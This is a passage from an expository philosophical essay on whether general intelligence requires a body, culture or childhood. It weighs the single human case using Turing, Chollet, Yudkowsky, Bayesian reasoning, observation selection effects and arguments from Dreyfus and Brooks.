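# Does intelligence need culture, a body or a childhood? What the single human case can show

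## The question and its terms

Human beings are the only creatures whose general intelligence nobody disputes. General intelligence here means the ability to acquire and use skills across a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. Everyone who has had it also had a body, grew up among people who passed on what they knew, and spent many years as a child. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists hold that nothing could have general intelligence without a body, a culture and a childhood, however it was built. Others hold that this is just how one species came by its intelligence, and that a different kind of system could come by it differently.

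### Turing's two remarks

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer, gave each view some support in remarks made within two years of each other. The first is in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report that, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, was not published in his lifetime. Turing wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. He thought a person must live among other people and absorb their techniques for about the first twenty years of life before he may add a few discoveries of his own.

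The second remark is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game. In that game an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the typed format because it draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. To get a machine to play well, he therefore suggested writing a program that simulates a child instead of an adult, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism", and then educating it. The machine might have no legs or eyes, but Turing wrote that "we need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." He cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as evidence that education can take place as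 long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

Keller's case supports less than Turing wanted it to. She lacked sight and hearing, but her teacher communicated with her through her hands. A human being can evidently do without two of the senses, but Keller's case doesn't show whether anything could do without all of them and without limbs as well.

The two remarks are compatible and need not mean that Turing changed his mind. The child machine of 1950 has no legs, but it still has a teacher. It is less clear how firmly Turing thought it needed one. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program by hand, roughly a billion digits, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He proposed education as a quicker method. In a later talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical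 Theory* (1951), he again held that education would be essential "in practice" if the machine was to become reasonably intelligent in a reasonably short time. This is a claim about time and labour, and it leaves open the possibility of an intelligent machine that nobody ever taught. But the sixty programmers would all have been to school, and they would have had to write into the program whatever education gives a child, so even a machine that had no lessons would still depend on human culture.

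Turing was also less decided about the body than the line about legs and eyes suggests. He guessed that only a very small fraction of the brain's storage serves the higher kinds of thinking and that most of it holds visual impressions, which makes the senses look separate from thinking. Yet he ended the paper with two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

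### What the terms mean

The definition of general intelligence given above combines breadth and efficiency. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) emphasise breadth. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different surroundings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had expressed a related idea as a formula in 2007. François Chollet, the engineer who wrote the neural-network library Keras, emphasises efficiency. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he regards intelligence as a measure of the ability to generalise and acquire new skills. Chollet also designed ARC-AGI-1, a test built around unfamiliar puzzles. In a remark quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), he equated failing it with a near-total inability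 to adapt to unfamiliar situations.

Something can have one strand without the other. A machine that stored the answers to a million tasks would have breadth, but it might be helpless at a new one. A newborn child has a great capacity to learn but can do almost nothing yet. This distinction affects the question about culture. If intelligence is the range of things one can do now, a person who grew up without any culture has much less of it, more or less by definition. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, the same person might in principle have as much as anyone and simply have had little to learn from. Whether they do is an empirical question, and evidence about one strand does not settle questions about the other.

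Many writers use a simpler standard and count a system as generally intelligent when it performs about as well as humans across a broad range of tasks. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* calls this intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection that it is anthropocentric. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and that humans can reach their goals in only a small range of environments. We could carry out almost none of our plans in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. A standard modelled on human performance rewards our particular mix of abilities, in which language comes easily and abstract logic does not.

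The human standard can also decide the present question in advance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues both take intelligence. A test filled with such tasks would make a body a requirement of general intelligence by construction, while a test filled with typed questions, like the imitation game, would make a body irrelevant. A fair test would need goals that a creature could reach in more than one way. Even then there would be no sharp threshold, because on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account generality is a matter of degree along a great many dimensions, and any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. We can reasonably ask only whether a system without, say, a body could handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person, even if the tasks were different.

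Embodiment means having a physical body through which one senses and acts on the world. An input and an output are not enough. Turing's child machine has both, since a teacher types to it and reads its replies, but it hardly has a body in the ordinary sense. Some definitions of intelligence already imply an answer to whether it needs a body. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* raises the objection that both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's treat intelligence as a property of software, which interacts with the world through an interpreter. The paper also ties a system's goals to its body. A reader who accepts the objection will find it slightly confused to ask what a mind could do without its body.

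Grounding is the connection between symbols or internal states and things outside them. A child who has carried coal has such a connection for the word "coal". A machine that has processed the word only alongside other words may have an indirect connection or none, and much of the argument about whether intelligence needs a body is about which of these is true.

Social learning is learning from the behaviour, products or teaching of others. Turing gave an argument for why so much of it happens through language. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments, since each amounts to a yes or a no. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would receive a great many blows. A teacher who can give instructions in a language can convey far more with far fewer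 punishments.

Cumulative culture is what people learn from one another when it builds up over generations beyond what any one of them could invent. In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau suggests that the intellectual powers that set humans apart from other animals may owe as much to their cultural environment as to their genes. He adds that parents can pass on features of that environment to their children, so natural selection can act on those features much as it acts on genes. If he is right, we cannot cleanly separate culture from the brain to see what the brain does unaided, because the two have a common history.

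Childhood is the long early period in which a human starts with few abilities and learns under the care of others while the brain is still growing. It combines a weak starting state, slow learning, a protector and a teacher, which need not occur together in a machine. A functional substitute is a different means by which a system gets what a body, a culture or a childhood supplies to humans. Humans can use functional substitutes too, as Keller did when she relied on touch for some of what sight and hearing usually provide.

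### Three meanings of "need"

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, so nobody could raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Much of their disagreement depends on which of at least three meanings "needs" has in the claim that intelligence "needs" something.

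A developmental need is something a human child must have to develop normal intelligence. A historical need is something without which human intelligence, or human achievement, would not have arisen as it did. A universal need is something every possible general intelligence must have.

Vision illustrates the difference. The human visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, does not develop well without visual input, so light is a developmental need for human sight. It is also a historical need, since our ancestors would probably not have evolved eyes or a visual cortex on a planet without light. But light is not a universal need for perceiving the shapes and positions of things, because bats can perceive them in the dark using echoes. Even a system that uses light need not have developed in it. An engineer can copy a working vision program onto a new machine,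 and the machine will see the first time it is exposed to light.

Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, gives an evolutionary explanation for why the cortex depends on light when other arrangements may be possible. When some feature of the environment is always present, a species is liable to acquire genes that assume its presence, because nothing selects against them. Biologists call the result experience-expectant development, meaning brain development that relies on input that was always present in the species' past. Yudkowsky thinks it extremely likely that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness and first seen light as an adult, humans would have evolved to manage without early light. The retina might, for instance, have sent the brain simple hallucinatory shapes to learn from. He applies the same reasoning to upbringing. Human children reliably grow up around other humans, so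 it would not be surprising if their basic habits of thought depended on other people being there as they developed.

With the three meanings apart, one can watch an argument slide from the first to the last:

1. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal intelligence.
2. So intelligence needs human company.
3. So a machine without human company, or something very like it, cannot be intelligent.

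The first line states a developmental need, and the third states a universal one. The second could mean either, and the argument only seems to work because the reader takes it in the developmental sense when coming from the first line and in the universal sense when moving on to the third. A valid argument would need the further premise that nothing else could supply what human company supplies. That premise might be true, but no number of observations of deprived children could establish it, because every one of those children has a human brain with human expectations built in.

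Yudkowsky's point is good against the slide, but it is weaker as a reason to believe that substitutes exist. Evolution never produced a child who thrives alone, but there was no selection pressure for one, so its absence is poor evidence that such a child is impossible. Nor is it evidence that such a child is possible. The darkness example is a plausible conjecture, but vision may be a favourable case, since a few flickering shapes could perhaps substitute for early light. Children learn a language and a great many techniques from other people, and it is much less obvious that a genome could hold a substitute for those. Yudkowsky says only that the dependence on others does not tell us how much information the environment is "storing", so the amount could be large or small. He also argues that engineers can build what evolution could not reach, as they did with wheels and steel. This widens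 the range of possible substitutes but does not show that any exist.

Enthusiasts for machine intelligence are more prone to the opposite mistake, which is to assume that if not every intelligence needs something, it must be easy to replace, or someone must know how to replace it. Turing's sixty programmers could do without a pupil, for example, but the work would take them fifty years.

### The space of possible minds

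The objection to Chollet draws on a picture that goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy recounts in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) that Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984 and set the task of describing that structure. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains that the space contains the minds that have evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial ones, those that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that anyone might build. In this picture humanity occupies one small region, which Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI shrinks to a dot.

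In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman urged researchers to study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, rather than only adult human ones. He wanted them to study each mind together with its niche, by which he meant the set of requirements it meets. The niche is easy to forget when people use Sloman's space in argument, but it ties each mind to its circumstances, so someone on Chollet's side could accept the idea. The idea is still in use. A talk synopsis from AISB (2026), the British society for research on AI, recommends mapping the properties of minds without giving priority to the human one, and warns that a narrower view encourages people both to anthropomorphise AI and to think of human cognition as merely machine-like.

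The picture also makes the claim of universal need precise. Let G be the set of all possible systems with general intelligence, and B the set of all possible systems with a body. If a body is a universal need, then G lies wholly inside B, so a single member of G outside B would refute the claim. Culture and childhood each have their own set and are tested separately in the same way, so culture might turn out to be necessary even if a body is not.

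The picture cannot establish that any member of G lies outside B. The size of the space does not guarantee one, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd number. Yampolskiy offers a proof that the number of possible minds is infinite, but he begins by equating all minds with software, which is close to what defenders of embodiment deny. Showing that G does lie inside B would take an argument about what any intelligent system must do, however it is built. The human example is not enough, because it is a single case.

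## What one case can and cannot show

The single human case proves that general intelligence is possible, and that a human brain with a body, a culture and a childhood is enough to produce it. It does not prove that every mind needs the body, the culture or the childhood, or that the best human performance is the best any mind could manage. Humans would be generally intelligent and have bodies whether all possible general intelligences had bodies or almost none did.

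People sometimes overstate this objection. The human case is still some evidence, and intelligence may still need a body, a culture or a childhood.

### Why billions of people count as one case

Billions of people can count as a single case if they all inherited a trait from the same ancestor. Every human being needs vitamin C in food, for example, because we all inherited the same broken gene from a common ancestor. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. A physician could confirm the human need in a billion patients without learning whether mammals in general share it.

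Biologists faced this problem with life itself. The philosopher Carlos Mariscal gives the history in his chapter of Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015). For nearly two thousand years, natural philosophers assumed that living things regularly arise from non-living matter. Each kind of organism could therefore have had its own origin and provided a separate test of any claim about life in general. Louis Pasteur then made spontaneous generation hard to believe, and Charles Darwin explained how species descend from earlier species. If all life on Earth has one ancestor, biology has a sample of one, and a feature that every organism shares may be a law of life or may only have been inherited from that ancestor.

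The number of cases depends on the question. If we ask whether human children need company to develop normally, each child is a separate case, and we can compare children who had company with children who had little. If we ask whether every possible intelligence needs company, all the children together are one case, because they all have the same kind of brain from the same source. A single history can also contain several cases. Mariscal gives the example of mass extinctions. Earth has had several, and diversity increased shortly after each, so a claim about recovery from extinction rests on more than one case, whereas we have only one case of human-level intelligence.

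A second difficulty is that a body, a culture and a childhood always come together in humans. General intelligence might need all three, none of them, or some combination, which makes eight possibilities. Under each one, an intelligent creature must have the things it needs but may also have the others. Humans have all three, so the human case fits all eight. Humans have also always had livers, slept, and lived on a planet with a moon. Anyone who infers that intelligence needs a body because humans have always had one has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't show that it needs a moon. A good reply is that we can see how a body might contribute to thinking and can't see how the moon would, but this reply relies on a theory of what bodies contribute, rather than on the fact that humans have always had them.

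The usual way to separate causes is to vary one while holding the others constant. Unusual human lives do this to some extent, but other causes always change too. A child without carers, for example, has also lost its teachers and often its food, so a bad outcome does not show which loss was responsible. No human case can show the effect of having no body, because everyone who has grown up has had one.

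### How much one case should change an opinion

The human case is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong it is. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that culture is a universal need. If the claim is true, any species that evolves general intelligence is certain to have culture. If it is false, such a species might still have culture, with probability q, because culture is useful or because it tends to develop in animals that live in groups. After observing humans, the person should raise the 50% to 1/(1 + q).

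If q is 90%, the result is about 53%, so the human case hardly changes the starting probability of 50%. If q is 10%, the same observation gives about 91%, which nearly settles the question. The result also depends on the starting probability, p. The formula is p / (p + (1 − p)q), which gives the following probabilities that culture is a universal need.

| Probability before observing humans | If q is 90% | If q is 50% | If q is 10% |
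|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

To estimate q, we would need to know how often intelligent species that could have managed without culture evolve it anyway. We could learn that from other intelligent species or from a well-tested theory of why culture evolves. Observing one species with culture is about what we should expect if q is 90%, and the same observation would not be very surprising if q were 50%.

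The human case should barely change opinions about whether intelligence needs a body. Natural selection works on organisms that survive and reproduce, so any mind that evolved belongs to something with a body, whether or not intelligence needs one. This puts q close to 100%. Something similar is true of childhood if it means only starting small and growing, as complex organisms generally do. A childhood as long as ours is less common, so its q may be lower.

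Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next event in a series, seems to offer a way to avoid choosing q. Yudkowsky states the rule in his reply to Chollet for MIRI, where he uses it to show how a simple predictor can learn from its surroundings. The rule assumes a coin that lands heads with some fixed but unknown frequency, with every frequency between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 2/3 after one head and no tails. If humans are the first flip, the rule seems to give the next general intelligence a 2/3 chance of having a culture.

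The rule assumes that each flip is a fair sample of the coin's behavior, but humans are not a fair sample of possible minds. They are among the minds that natural selection could reach from the starting conditions on one planet. If an urn has a small hole in it, the balls that roll out may all be small, but we learn very little from them about the balls still inside.

The rule's answer also depends on how one counts. If all of humanity is one flip, the chance that the next mind has culture is 2/3, but if each of eight billion people is a flip, the chance is almost 1. Even with a fair sample, the rule would give the chance that the next mind has culture, not the chance that culture is a universal need. A universal need means that every mind has it, so the frequency would have to be exactly 1. When every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the probability of any exact value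 is zero, and it stays at zero after any number of heads. The 67% in the table matches Laplace's 2/3 by coincidence. It is the probability that someone who began at 50% and set q at 50% would now give to culture being a universal need.

### The same problem in biology

Carol Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, is pessimistic about the single-case problem in biology. Seed Magazine (2007) reported her opinion that scientists cannot begin to understand what life is until they find forms of it profoundly different from those on Earth. Cleland (2012), in *Life without definitions*, therefore sketched a way to look for further examples without first settling on a definition. She thinks there are scientific reasons to suspect that life on Earth may be untypical, in addition to the logical problem of having only one example. Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory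 of Life*, points out that life could differ from the familiar kind in its molecules, and that researchers have explored how metabolism and reproduction might work with elements other than carbon.

Mariscal retells an analogy about a scientist who has to discover the essential features of mammals by studying only zebras. She might dismiss mammary glands because only the females have them, and conclude that mammals are striped animals with hooves. Culture could be like the stripes, conspicuous in humans but not essential to intelligence. It could also be like the mammary glands, in which case dismissing it as a peculiarity of our species would mean overlooking an essential feature.

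Cleland (2013), in *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?*, argues that people have based theories of life mainly on plants and animals, which are a rare and fairly recent form of it. She is not entirely pessimistic, however. If life on Earth can reveal general principles, she expects to find them among microbes, which are much older and more diverse. So the part of a single example that we know best may be a poor guide even to the rest of that example. Theories of intelligence that treat an educated adult as the standard example run a similar risk.

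Mariscal is more optimistic. He objects that "mammal" names a branch of the family tree, united only by common ancestry, so we should not expect a general principle of mammals. A scientist who could study only zebras could still work out how they fit their surroundings, and could reasonably expect similar creatures under similar pressures to have matching adaptations. Mariscal also argues that some facts about Earth life have no purely local explanation. For example, large predators are few compared with plants because of how energy passes along the food chain. Someone who thinks this is peculiar to Earth would have to explain every instance by local accidents, without using thermodynamics or evolution.

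He proposes that a claim applies only as widely as its least general justification. A justification may rest on logic and probability, the laws of physics and chemistry, or the principles of evolution. It may also rest on the initial state of the universe or the planet, later historical accidents, or conditions that just happen to hold at the same time. So a claim about all life must not rest on historical accidents of life on Earth.

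Mariscal's main example contrasts two claims about heredity. The first is that all life uses the genetic code we know, in which 64 three-letter sequences specify 20 amino acids. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, explained the code's universality by common descent. Once organisms depended on the code, almost any change to it would have altered many proteins at once and killed the organism. This explains why an established code persists, but a different start could have led to a different code. Our code does seem good at limiting errors, and Mariscal cites an estimate that 99.97% of alternatives are worse at this. But thousands of possible codes would be equally good, so the code's quality does not make it necessary.

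The other claim is that heredity is digital, meaning that it uses a code of discrete units. The justification is that analog copies degrade. If someone photocopies a poem, then photocopies each new copy in turn, specks build up until nobody can read it. A lineage that has to pass on its features indefinitely needs a way of copying that does not accumulate noise. This argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Earth, so if it is sound, it holds for life anywhere. Mariscal leaves it to the relevant scientists to decide whether it is sound, and notes that some inheritance on Earth does look analog. His test shows only how widely an argument would apply if it were sound. It can't rule out that a claim is universally true when the only known justification for it is specific to Earth.

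When we apply the test to the claim that intelligence needs culture, the result depends on the argument for the claim. The argument from children who grow up without human company rests on a fact about how human brains develop, so it applies only to humans and perhaps their close relatives.

A better argument is that no individual lives long enough to discover everything it would need. Suppose a wide range of tasks takes a million discoveries, and a lone learner makes ten a year. It would need a hundred thousand years, so it has to get most of them from others. The same arithmetic applies to any learner, but the rate of discovery and the lifespan depend on the learner. A machine that made a million discoveries a year would finish in one. The argument therefore covers only learners that are too slow to make the discoveries within their lifetimes, which may include many possible minds but not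 all of them.

Another argument is that any learner must start with some assumptions or get some information from outside. This is close to a mathematical claim and may well hold for all minds, so it has the widest reach of the three arguments. But evolution, an engineer or the learner's own experience could supply the information, so this argument is also the least relevant to anything we would recognise as a culture.

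### Why we would see success in any case

Humans are also an unrepresentative sample because only worlds containing observers are ever observed, a bias called an observation selection effect. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this bias affects a popular argument made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too. The argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

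Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks back at its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. The fact that we evolved therefore does not show which scenario is true.

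Whether our existence is evidence in some other way depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here all the people God has created. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel and the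 odds are even.

If we reason as random members of the class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not support either scenario over the other, since all such beings evolved. If we also favour hypotheses with more observers, the odds of Non-hard Intelligence rise by a factor of 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. Strangely, the same principle also means that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

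Those who rely on self-sampling alone need evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. One kind is the independent evolution of clever animals such as the octopus. Another is timing, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times ranging from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours. If we count only the attempts in which all five locks open within the hour, the three hardest locks take about the same time as each other, and even a lock with an expected time of a million years would on average take a fraction of an hour. The time left over also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.

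We can use the time Earth has left to limit the number of hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as t to the power n. Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared four-fifths of the way through, with 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8 to the seventh power, or 21%, of the planets that complete all the steps would do so this early. If there were a hundred, only about one in five billion would. So there were probably not hundreds of hard steps, but the calculation doesn't show how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Most of what distinguishes human culture appeared in that period. Under this model,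 the origin of human culture could therefore have involved one wildly improbable event, but a series of them is unlikely.

They conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The Self-Indication Assumption supports the argument strongly, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Nobody has settled which assumption is right, so their conclusion is a fairly weak endorsement of the argument.

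The paper also bears on whether intelligence needs culture, though that was not its subject. If intelligence needs some innovation, every intelligent species will find it in its own past, however improbable it was. An innovation that intelligence does not need will probably be in that past only if it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. If we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have it, finding it on Earth should make us favour 100% by a hundred to one. For the same reason, the fact that we have culture is evidence that it is not both unnecessary and rare. It could still be necessary, or unnecessary and common, and knowing q from the earlier calculation would help us decide between these.

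### Two statements from 2026

Researchers still draw conclusions from the single case. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role in general intelligence. They observe that all agreed examples of intelligent agents are embodied, and that human abilities are continuous with those of other animals. For these reasons, they hypothesise that general intelligence needs embodiment, though embodiment may not be enough.

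The existence of intelligent humans shows that intelligence is possible in a body, which nobody doubts, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs one. The fact that all the examples have bodies adds very little, because evolution would have given them bodies whether or not intelligence required it. The continuity between humans and other animals doesn't help either, since other animals have bodies for the same reason.

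Fellous and colleagues do better, because they offer an account of what a body does. They suggest that an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and is changed by them will gain the experience it needs to understand them, along with rewards and punishments that mean something to it. But they present this as a natural path to flexible behaviour, and there might be others.

Two of their definitions also affect how strong the hypothesis is. They count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on an environment in a continuous loop, so a program that existed entirely in a virtual world could qualify. This is much weaker than the claim that intelligence needs a physical body. They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. If someone built a bodiless system that could do everything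 a person can, a defender of the hypothesis could still call its intelligence simulated. Without an independent way to tell the two kinds apart, it is hard to see what would count against the hypothesis.

Bakshi (2026), an attorney in New Delhi, takes the difficulty more seriously in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He says that human intelligence is a sample of one and calls this "the condition under which the question must be addressed". To keep human peculiarities out of his list of requirements, he adopts a necessity criterion, under which a property stays on the list only if a system without it would fail to be generally intelligent across some non-trivial class of domains.

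This criterion has the right aim, but to apply it we have to know what a system without the property could do. We could learn that from such a system or from a theory of what any intelligence must do. The human case provides neither, so for a body or a culture the criterion leaves us with the original question. It is also rather easy to satisfy. A creature that cannot smell might never be able to make perfume, but few people would call smell a requirement for general intelligence.

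Bakshi's record suggests that the criterion filtered out little. He began with thirty candidate requirements and ended with twenty-three. He explains all seven removals as merging overlapping candidates or dividing one candidate's content among others. He doesn't report removing any because an intelligence could do without it. Curiosity is still on the list, although he says it is unresolved whether general intelligence needs it.

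He also asks that at least two independent traditions support each requirement, and draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. But anthropologists, lawyers and economists all study human beings. When they agree, we can be more confident about what humans are like, just as we can trust a description of a zebra more when several zoologists agree on it, but we still don't have a second case to compare with humans.

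Bakshi says that the strong claim about embodiment, that a disembodied system cannot achieve general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence. On culture, he separates having the products of past learning from taking part in passing learning on, and he finds it harder to establish that intelligence needs the second. He admits that the necessity criterion is easier to state than to satisfy. Yet he concludes that the path to artificial general intelligence, if there is one, runs through both embodiment and cultural transmission, when neither has been shown to meet that criterion.

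### Whether human performance is a ceiling

A single case is also a poor guide to the upper limit. In the essay Yudkowsky answered, Chollet argued that if the brain were the main factor in problem-solving, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power. Mostly they don't, and he concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body, living in our world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

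In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objects that humans vary too little for this. Suppose that a complex mental ability needs ten separate genetic parts and that half the population has each of them. If people inherit the parts independently, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. The ability then appears too rarely for natural selection to favour the parts because of it. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has nearly all of it. Einstein had the same basic equipment as everyone else, perhaps in a slightly better version. Comparing him with an average person shows the effect of small differences within one design, but little about what a different design could do.

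Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with chimpanzees. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees would have found that even the cleverest do not build rockets, but would have been wrong to conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. He also points to a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed all human players, though playing one game well is far from general intelligence.

Chollet can reasonably answer that his point was about the surroundings. If surroundings limit what people achieve, a better brain in the same surroundings will gain little, and the modest success of very clever people is some evidence for this. But that evidence covers only the range of human brains, and Chollet did not defend the assumption needed to extend it to brains far outside that range. Yudkowsky's argument only removes a reason for believing in a ceiling near the human level. It does not show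 that any mind can go much higher, or that one could do so without a culture.

### The objection turned round

The single-case problem also applies to people who think that minds can do without a body, a culture or a childhood. They often point out that one example can't establish a need, then go on as if they had shown that there isn't one. In the Bayesian calculation q can't exceed 100%, so observing humans can raise the probability that culture is a universal need or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Someone who was undecided and leans towards "unnecessary" after considering only the human case has moved in the wrong direction.

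Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario is also a problem for this side. If workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare, we can't assume that one exists for every combination of conditions, and perhaps none of them works without culture. We don't know whether the scenario is true, but our existence doesn't rule it out unless we accept the Self-Indication Assumption.

A single general intelligence without a culture would show that intelligence doesn't need one, but whether any artificial system qualifies is disputed. Until there is an agreed example, the full human combination of culture, body and childhood is the only one known to work. The body or the childhood may be unnecessary, but an engineer can't learn this from the human case.

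## Arguments that thinking requires a body

A sound argument about what any thinking thing must do would avoid the single-case problem, because it would not depend on the human example. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to show in this way that thinking requires a body. Most of them opposed the 1976 claim by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that a physical symbol system, something much like a digital computer, has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that this view leaves the body out of thinking altogether, as did most later neural-network research.

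### Knowing what matters

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known early argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). In outline:

1. To act intelligently in an unfamiliar situation, one has to notice the few facts that matter and ignore countless others.
2. Rules cannot pick out those facts, because one would need more rules to say when each rule applies, and still more rules for those.
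3. People avoid this regress because they have bodies with needs and practised skills, so some things matter to them before they start to reason.
4. Nothing without such a body could avoid the regress.
5. So general intelligence requires a body with needs.

A hungry person in an unfamiliar kitchen looks in the cupboards without first listing every fact about the kitchen and ruling out the irrelevant ones, such as the number of floor tiles. Dreyfus thought most human skill worked this way, and that we rely on rules mainly as beginners or when something goes wrong.

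The history of AI gave him some support. Mitchell recounts that the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which followed rules that human experts had written, often failed in new situations. The experts had relied on common sense that they never put into the rules.

But this evidence is about rules and people. To show that all intelligence needs a body, Dreyfus has to claim that nothing without one could avoid the regress, and this claim is much less secure. A neural network does not work from written rules. Training adjusts the strengths of its connections until it does well, and it can come to respond to some features of a situation and ignore others even though it has no bodily needs. In 1992 Dreyfus replied that a network could learn from its own experience to make the associations we make only if it shared our needs and desires and had a humanlike body. He may be right, but a system that generalised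 differently from us could still reach a wide range of goals. His reply supports the claim that humanlike intelligence needs a body, and his account of skill supports at most the claim that a body is needed for intelligence to develop.

### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from machines he had built. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he described robots with layers of simple control, each running from sensors to motors. One layer kept a robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. There was no central model of the room for the layers to consult. One can reconstruct an argument for the body from his work:

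1. Robots can behave sensibly in real surroundings by linking perception directly to action, without a central model of the world.
2. Evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than to add language and reasoning, so perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence.
3. So intelligence grows out of perception and action.
4. Perception and action require a body.
5. So intelligence requires a body.

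Moravec, whom Mitchell quotes, wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of evolutionary experience, and he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer" on top of it. This would explain why programmers found it easier to make a computer play checkers than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

If this is right, human reasoning depended historically on perception and movement, since it arose in animals that already had both. It doesn't follow that every mind must acquire its abilities in that order. An animal that could reason but not find food would have died, whereas engineers can keep a machine running before it can do anything for itself. A robot that avoids walls without a central model shows that some behaviour is possible without one, but it doesn't show that a system with a model and no body would be unintelligent.

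Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, read Brooks as saying that perception and action are the only components intelligence needs. That implies a need for a body only if perception and action must be physical. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, dispute this premise. They see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language. A robot can control some of what it observes, for instance by going round the back of a box. Beaulieu and Kriegman think this makes learning more efficient but not different in kind, because a machine without a body could infer causes and effects from a large enough set of relevant data. That may be too optimistic if the data come only from watching, since several causal explanations can fit the same observations, no matter how many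 are collected. The learner may have to intervene, but it could do so without a body, for instance by changing a line of code and rerunning the program.

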